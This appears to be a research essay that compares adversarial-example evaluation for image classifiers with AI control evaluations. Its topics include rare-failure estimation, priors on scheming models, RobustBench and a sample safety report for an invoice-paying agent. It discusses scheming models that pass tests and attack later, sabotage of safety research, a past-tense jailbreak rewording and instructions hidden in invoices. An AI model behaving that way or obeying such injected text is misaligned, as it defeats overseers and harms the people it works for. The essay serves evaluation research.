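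Image researchers mostly search for rare failures instead of estimating how often they occur. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion, whereas an adversary who searches deliberately may find it. Some researchers do measure the rate. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines probabilistic robustness as the chance that a random change does not fool the classifier. An image for which one change in a billion fools the classifier would score almost 100% on that measure but 0 in robust accuracy.

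A red team can use fewer test runs because it knows when its own policy attacks. If the policy attacks on one task in 10,000, testers can run only the tasks where it attacks, measure how often the attack succeeds, and multiply that rate by 1/10,000. This is a simple form of importance sampling, in which testers oversample rare cases and then give them less weight.

### Estimating rare failures from small samples

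*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to the random variation in a language model's answers. The researchers first measured how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

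To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample $k$ answers from it and calculate

$$\text{estimated rate}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give answer $x_i$, and $h$ is 1 if a judge model rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method can estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain no failure at all about 95% of the time.

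The researchers also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, and 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a rate of one in a million. But a factor of about 200,000 is too large to ignore, so a precise rate for one input may be a poor guide to the risk in a deployment.

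In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They adjust the model's weights to make the failure common, then correct for the change in the same way. They tested this on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the extra training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. Both models tested were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

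The main danger in this approach is that the altered model may fail in different ways from the original. If it seldom produces a kind of failure that accounts for much of the original's risk, most estimates will be too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that estimates can also fall to zero for the rarest events, in which case a zero means only that the method found no such events. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and keep shifting effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the failure.

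All four papers concern failures in a model's output, but a deployment also receives many different inputs. If query $i$ produces a failure with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure over $n$ queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure give the same 63% chance of at least one failure as 100 attempts at 1%. In practice, most of the risk often comes from a few queries, and a small test may not include any of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the test. It fits a straight line between $-\log(-\log p_i)$ and the logarithm of how rare such a query is, using the ten queries with the highest failure probability $p_i$, and extends the line to larger numbers of queries.

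When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts for the single most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of their experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a keyword in it. This is quicker than sampling, but that probability may not match the chance of useful harmful advice.

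Their method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for ordinary users but much less so for an attacker who adapts. A scheming model raises a different problem. These methods estimate how often a model fails when it behaves as it did in the test, but a schemer may pass every test and then attack at a moment it chooses.

### From a conditional score to an overall risk

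Control's safety figure sidesteps this problem by assuming that the model is hostile. To get from there to an overall risk, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{can scheme})\times P(\text{will scheme}\mid\text{can})\times P(\text{unacceptable outcome}\mid\text{will scheme})$$

A control evaluation estimates only the last term. The first two together give the prior probability that the model is a schemer. With a safety score of 90, a prior of 1% gives an overall risk of 0.1%, and a prior of 50% gives 5%. A company needs this overall risk to compare the danger from its own model with other risks, such as a competitor developing such a model first.

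There is no agreed way to estimate the prior. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* includes the formula as an aid to reasoning but says that current numerical estimates "would very likely be miscalibrated". It also says that arguments about whether a model will scheme are too immature to base a safety case on. Redwood Research notes that developers and people worried about safety often start from different priors. It expects the evidence to stay confusing enough that developers can partly discredit the concern.

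Testers can look for evidence of scheming directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acting as a research assistant in a simulated AI company sabotages safety research. It also tests whether the model can tell an evaluation from real use, because a schemer that can may behave well until the test is over. Suppose the prior probability of scheming is 5% and a schemer would pass such a test 90% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability only to 4.5%. If a schemer would pass half the time, a pass lowers it to 2.6%. A schemer might pass even without recognising the test, if it judged sabotage too risky.

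Assuming the model is hostile means setting the prior probability that it is a schemer to 100%. This overstates the overall risk unless the model is a schemer, but people who disagree about the prior can still agree on the safety score.

For an image classifier, the equivalent of the prior is the share of inputs that attackers alter, which depends on the application. Carlini and colleagues remark that attackers may have little financial motive to fool self-driving cars, although papers often use that example. The share can also differ between classes. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) sets it separately for each class. In its spam-filter example, the attacker alters every spam email and no legitimate ones. A test that also altered legitimate emails would count errors that no spammer wants to cause.

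The earlier formula for overall accuracy weights clean and robust accuracy by the share of attacks, which works only if neither score depends on that share. Clean accuracy did depend on it in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), which tested defences that respond to the stream of incoming queries. The defences were trained with attacks making up half of all queries, and their clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points when the attacks were removed.

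A 5% share of attacks also differs in kind from a 5% prior that a model is scheming. Attacks on a classifier are spread over many inputs, so a company can count the ones it notices and average over the rest. Scheming is a property of the model, so every copy shares it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a second employee can usually be trusted to check the first. Copies of an AI, he said, are probably either all scheming or all honest.

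Suppose a company runs 1,000 deployments, each with a 5% chance of a hostile model and a 10% chance of failure if the model is hostile. The expected number of failures is five, whether the deployments use unrelated models or all share one. With unrelated models, the chance of at least one failure is 99%. With a shared model, it is about 5%, but a hostile model would cause about 100 failures. The average over deployments doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

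### Severity

Even an exact probability of failure doesn't measure how much harm the failure does. Robust accuracy counts every wrong label as one error, whether the classifier mistakes a lorry for a car or a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose owner may care only about malicious programs that it labels harmless.

Control evaluations focus on a serious failure, but they too record only whether it happened. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* lists unacceptable outcomes that include a significant delay to safety research and the release of a new pathogen. A test that counted either as the failure would give both the same weight. Rare-failure estimates have the same limitation. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count only scores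 of 0.75 or above as harmful, so an answer scored 0.5 does not count as a failure.

To include severity, testers would have to separate the kinds of failure and give each a cost:

$$\text{expected harm}=\sum_{k}P(\text{failure of kind }k)\times\text{cost}_k$$

Suppose one deployment has a safety score of 90 and its typical failure costs $1 million, while another has a score of 98 and its typical failure costs $20 million. Under a hostile policy, the expected loss per run is $100,000 for the first and $400,000 for the second, although the second looks safer because it fails one-fifth as often.

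Weights for the severity of each failure can't simply be added after the test, because they also affect which attack policy is the worst. If a red team can choose between a 10% chance of a minor failure and a 2% chance of a serious one, and is told to cause failures as often as possible, it will choose the minor one. The published score will then contain no information about the attack that would do the most harm.

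## Writing a report that both fields could use

A published score depends on the definition of failure, the red team's instructions and the number of test runs, so readers need to see these next to the score. The RobustBench leaderboard partly met this need for research on adversarial examples. When Croce and colleagues described it, the field already had more than 3,000 papers, and it was often unclear which defences worked and which only made the usual attacks fail.

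### What RobustBench standardised

A classifier has to meet three conditions to enter. Its output must generally respond to small changes in the input, so that an attack has a gradient to follow. It must always give the same answer for the same image. And it can't solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because gradients then take far more computation. Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without becoming much harder to fool.

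Entrants must also publish a paper and submit the trained network, and the organisers run AutoAttack on it themselves. If an entrant supplies only a score, the organisers list it temporarily as "unverified" and may later remove it.

AutoAttack has a built-in warning that flags scores that may be unreliable. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the infinity norm, RobustBench flags two of the 98 defended networks, the neural ODE defence and k-winners-take-all, and stronger attacks did lower both scores a lot. But it lists both versions of MeanSparse as not flagged, and their scores later fell by two to three points. It lists the flag as "unknown" for another 31 networks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes a check that needs less computation and finds the same problems by examining how the gradient-based attacks failed.

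Outsiders can submit better attacks, but few of the corrections clearly came from them. Sixteen of the 98 networks have a best-known score below their AutoAttack score. Twelve of these lower scores come from the defenders' own evaluations, and they differ from the AutoAttack scores by at most 0.4 points. Croce's group produced the correction for k-winners-take-all, which leaves at most three from outsiders. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, an attack called MALT lowered the leader's score by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000.

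The shared networks may have been as useful as the ranking. Attack researchers had mostly tested on two well-known defended networks per dataset, and some attacks had probably become specialised to them. RobustBench let anyone load more than 80 networks with two lines of code. The Croce group's own tutorial shows what else people can find out this way. On 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. (Averaged over many kinds of image damage, adversarial training helps.)

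### What a leaderboard rewards

Testing every network with the same attack made progress measurable. Under AutoAttack, Mądry's network scores 44.04% and the 2024 leader scores 73.71%, a gain of about 30 points in six years.

A high rank also became a goal in itself. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) calls a top rank on RobustBench "compelling evidence" that a method works. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls RobustBench the reference benchmark, although the newest defence on its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard dates from 2024.

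Researchers can tune a defence to AutoAttack without meaning to. If they try ten designs and keep the one with the best AutoAttack score, they are selecting partly for designs that AutoAttack works poorly against. MeanSparse lost its lead on CIFAR-10 and first place on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard after someone adapted the attack to it. This is why the "best known" robust accuracy column matters, even though it seldom changes.

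*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong because a simple detector recognises its altered images almost perfectly at a perturbation limit of 8/255. That conclusion doesn't follow, because AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detectors, unlike the attacks that Carlini and Wagner had already used to bypass them. The result does show that a common attack is a fair test only for the kind of defence it was built to attack.

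### What AI control could adopt

AI control has no equivalent of AutoAttack and is unlikely to get one soon, because a good red-team policy depends on the tools and safeguards of the particular deployment. RobustBench's admission rules don't suit control either, because they would exclude any safeguard that inspects a random sample of actions, and random inspection is one of the better ideas in the field. A more suitable rule would require that outsiders be able to run a faithful copy of the deployment and read everything the red team could read.

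Outside re-evaluation is the most valuable practice to copy and the hardest to sustain. An earlier site, RobustML, collected claims about image defences and relied entirely on volunteers to test them. Croce and colleagues report that the volunteers didn't do so often enough. Attacking a control deployment takes far more work than attacking an image classifier, so the best solution is to pay for it. A developer or a government institute could commission a second red team for the few deployments where a failure would be very serious. Developers could also release the records of their test runs, so that outsiders can at least check the scoring without running anything.

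A best-known safety score would be easy to publish but hard to keep meaningful, because outsiders may use different rules and the deployment may change before they finish. Each score therefore needs to be tied to one version of the system and one set of rules. It would also help to require the model to carry out the winning attack itself.

A report can state the attacker's effort in a few lines. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for one narrow category of misuse and more like ten minutes for others. A success rate alone would hide this roughly 30-fold difference. Hours are hard to compare because experts work faster than beginners and teams get faster with practice, so testers can report them alongside the team's experience, the number of attempts, the computation used (which risk-compute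 curves already record) and the best score at intermediate dates.

### What image research could adopt

RobustBench already lists clean accuracy, so a usefulness axis would need little new data. But it lacks a fair undefended baseline, and *VanillaBench* showed how hard it is to find one afterwards. Entrants could follow Bunzel's advice and train a second version of their network without the defense. If adversarial training runs a ten-step attack before each update, it needs about 11 passes through the network where ordinary training needs one, so training the second version would add roughly 9% to the compute.

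Defining serious failures makes little sense for CIFAR-10, where any ranking of errors by seriousness would be arbitrary, but it makes more sense for road signs, malware or ballots. Testers would name the errors that matter and aim the attack at those. A road-sign classifier might have only 60% robust accuracy overall yet withstand nearly every attempt to make it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. It could also have high robust accuracy overall and often fail against that particular attack.

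A deployed classifier may be one component of a system that also includes a detector, a second sensor or a person who checks doubtful cases. A score for the whole system would better reflect what its owner cares about. But an attack can't compute gradients through a human reviewer, and extra components can make a weak classifier look robust merely because they keep the attack from running. Researchers could publish two scores, one for the classifier alone under the common attack and one for the system under an attack adapted to all of it. A large gap between them would be a reason to look closely at the other components.

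### Can language-model safety be measured this well?

These proposals assume that testers of language models can define a failure, search for strong attacks and repeat each other's results. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that all three have become harder.

A wrong label from a classifier is clearly a failure, but "harmful" text from a language model has no formal definition. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage and it does, the attack has technically succeeded, although the user has learned nothing new. Searching for attacks is also harder because text changes in discrete steps, which makes gradients a poor guide, and people still find better attacks than programs do. Another language model usually judges the answers. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can then get a nearly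 perfect score, because it misses the same harmful answers that the judge misses.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same diagnosis and concentrates on the remedy. It proposes splitting the problem into parts that a program can score. For example, a benchmark could test only whether an attack gets a model to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or developers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The testers would then know that a successful input exists, so if an attack didn't find one, they would know the attack was too weak. This matters because the usual check, giving the attack an unlimited budget, no longer works. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limits and no added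 defence.

Like Schwinn and colleagues, Rando and colleagues recommend small formal problems when the aim is scientific understanding. They accept loosely defined attacks when the aim is to expose a real danger. Both groups disagree more sharply with people who think small problems are a distraction, though Schwinn and colleagues present that case fairly. One example that supports it is that rewording a harmful request in the past tense got past most leading models at the time. People found this trick after automated attacks had missed it, and a benchmark that allowed only a narrow, well-defined set of changes to a request could easily have left it out.

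The history of the 8/255 budget gives some support to both sides. Because the problem was well defined, researchers could prove that dozens of defences had failed and measure the later gains. Yet after a decade the problem remains unsolved, and a solution would cover only one artificial kind of attacker. Rando and colleagues reply that a field which can't make progress on the small problem has little hope of making progress on the large one. That is a persuasive reason to keep small problems, but not to work only on them.

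Their subtitle now looks too pessimistic about prompt injection. They concede that the attacker's goal there is often clear. AgentDojo's programs can check whether the attacker reached it, and SecPO made measurable progress against an adaptive attack on that benchmark. Control evaluations can also use clear failures that a program can check, such as a payment or a planted flaw in code, which avoids much of the difficulty of defining a successful attack. Searching for attacks remains a problem, since these evaluations still depend on inventive people.

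### Retesting, silent updates and secrecy

Outsiders broke more than 50 published defences when most work was on image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that outsiders will do the same for language models. Even the smallest models in common benchmarks have more than seven billion parameters, the attacks are inefficient, and many researchers lack the money or the incentive to check somebody else's defence.

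Another problem is that developers change closed models without notice. In 2023, researchers found that attacks built on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Developers soon updated some of the commercial models, and outsiders still can't tell whether the updates made them more robust or only added a filter. Schwinn and colleagues propose giving researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period. Companies would have to pay to keep these old versions running, and the versions would still have their known weaknesses. Limiting access to approved testers would reduce the danger but not the expense.

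Publishing an attack on a CIFAR-10 network harms nobody, but publishing a working jailbreak helps anyone who reads it to misuse the model. A detailed red-team policy may also end up in the training data of later models, where a scheming model could learn from it. However, Rando and colleagues warn that when companies keep researchers from examining a system, serious weaknesses can survive until somebody exploits them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules, effort and scores immediately, give the full attack to the developer and a second team of testers, and release the details once they no longer help an attacker. Until then, readers would have to trust the second team, which is still better than trusting the developer alone.

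### How privacy research changed its headline number

Research on privacy attacks offers an example of a field replacing a misleading measure, and of how long that takes. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Until about 2021, papers mostly reported the attack's accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members.

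*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows that two attacks with the same average accuracy can pose different threats. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is a serious threat to anybody.

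Average accuracy was also misleading for a real attack. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time, worse than a coin flip, on the 1% of records it rated most likely to be members of the training data. It was good only at recognising records that were not in the training data.

Carlini and colleagues proposed reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members), such as 0.1%. They also asked for the full curve on a logarithmic scale, so readers can see the low rates.

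The field has largely adopted the measure. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) notes that many papers had done so, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes a consensus. But *ImpMIA* (2025) still calls averages common practice. It gives the example of two attacks that look similar on average, although at a false-positive rate of 0.01% one identifies 2.76% of members and the other identifies 0.11%.

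The new measure also has gaps because it still averages over people. Aerni and colleagues show this with an absurd "defence" that publicly announces whether one chosen person's record was in the training data. That person has no privacy, yet on a dataset of 50,000 records the attack's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by only 0.002 percentage points. When they adapted attacks to five real defences and aimed them at the most vulnerable records, they found about ten times as much leakage as earlier tests had. None of the five beat a well-tuned version of a standard method that adds noise during training. The papers proposing them had used much less accurate versions of that method for comparison, so weak baselines made these defences look better too.

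*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) agrees that the most vulnerable records matter most but finds that measuring the new rate for each record would take too much computation. It suggests going back to a type of average, calculated for each record.

Measuring very low false-positive rates also requires a large test set. *Membership Inference Attacks fueled by Few-Short Learning to detect privacy leakage* (2025) objects that the meaning of such rates depends on the size of the set. With 25,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.001% would mean misclassifying a quarter of a record.

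Jebreel and colleagues add that the measure ignores how rare members are. If a share $p$ of the candidates are members, then the share of accusations that are correct is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\times\text{TPR}}{p\times\text{TPR}+(1-p)\times\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. On CIFAR-10, the attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced identifies 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one candidate in ten is a member, 90% of its accusations are correct, which falls short of the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require. If one in 100 is, only 46% are correct. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) proposes a rule for matching claims to evidence: a paper that claims to identify single documents should report the low-rate figure and the precision at a stated share of members, and a paper with only an average should limit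 its claims to whole collections.

Control researchers could use the measure directly for their monitors, whose false alarms take up reviewers' time. A company may only have enough reviewers to handle a false-alarm rate of up to 0.1%, and a monitor's average accuracy doesn't show how many attacks it catches at that rate.

### Current leaderboards and the law

Several organisations now rank the safeguards of deployed language models, each in its own units. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers got past the safeguards of two models for less than $300 each, but not those of the other two. For those two, the result is only a lower bound on the cost, so readers need to know how much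 the testers spent before they gave up.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, each with its own scoring guide. The leaderboard based on it, Scale Labs' *Fortress*, measures both whether safeguards block harmful answers and whether they let helpful ones through, so it already has something like a usefulness axis. But as with any fixed set of attacks, a developer can train against similar prompts. The security company F5 also publishes a ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), which in August 2026 gave Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 and listed its average performance, 59.90%, alongside. Nobody can convert a price in dollars into a share of blocked prompts or a vendor's index, so the three rankings can't correct each other the way AutoAttack and later attacks do on RobustBench.

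Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't specify a test protocol, attack budget or passing score. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a legal analysis that found difficulties in turning the article into technical standards. Until such standards exist, a company could offer a score at 8/255, a month of red-teaming or a list of blocked prompts as evidence of robustness, and a regulator would struggle to compare them.

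### A joint report for an invented system

Suppose a company runs an agent that checks suppliers' invoices and pays them. A second model gives each payment a suspicion score, and a person reviews payments above a threshold. Outsiders can attack the agent by hiding instructions in an invoice, and the agent's own model might be a schemer, so both fields have something to measure. A one-page report could look like this:

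| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent 3.2, with model, instructions and safeguards unchanged throughout the tests |
| Serious failure | More than $10,000 reaches an account that belongs to no supplier, and nobody stops it within a day. Bank records decide, not a judge model |
| One run | A working week of 200 invoices. The run ends if a reviewer catches an attack |
| Outside attacker | May write anything in up to five invoices per run. Knows the safeguards and the second model's instructions |
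| Hostile model | A red-team policy controls all the agent's outputs. Has the same knowledge, and may attack on any invoice or wait |
| Effort, outside attacker | Two experienced testers, 120 hours, 40,000 automated attempts |
| Effort, hostile model | Three experienced testers, 160 hours over four weeks. Lowest safety found at the standard setting: 97 after one week, 93 after two, 91 after four |
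| Usefulness | Value of invoices paid correctly and on time, minus reviewers' wages, as a percentage of the same agent's value without safeguards. 100 honest runs per setting, accurate to within two points |
| Best-known safety | 88 (83–92) against the hostile model at the standard setting, from an outside team under the same rules |
| Known gaps | The red team was still finding better attacks at the deadline. The outside team tried only one setting. Thefts below $10,000 and leaked data don't count. Nobody has estimated how likely the model is to be hostile or how often outsiders will attack |

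The points on the trade-off curve come from 200 attacked runs for each combination of setting and attacker. The testers responded anew to each setting. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Setting | Usefulness | Safety, outside attacker | Safety, hostile model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | 25 (20–31) | 3 (1–6) |
| Loose | 97 | 82 (76–87) | 68 (61–74) |
| Standard | 91 | 95 (91–97) | 91 (86–94) |
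| Strict | 78 | 97 (94–99) | 96 (92–98) |

The report would also vary the outside attacker's budget, as in a robustness-perturbation curve. At the standard setting, safety is 98 with one planted invoice, 95 with five and 88 with twenty. An image researcher could fill in the same page by replacing the invoice counts with a norm and several values of ε, and using the same network with standard training as the baseline.

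A reader can use these results to question the company's choices. Moving from the standard to the strict setting lowers usefulness by 13 points and raises safety against a hostile model by five, but with 200 runs per setting the true gain in safety could be anything from almost nothing to about ten points. In the row without safeguards, the outside attack still fails in a quarter of runs, so part of the safety score of 95 at the standard setting is due to a weak attack.
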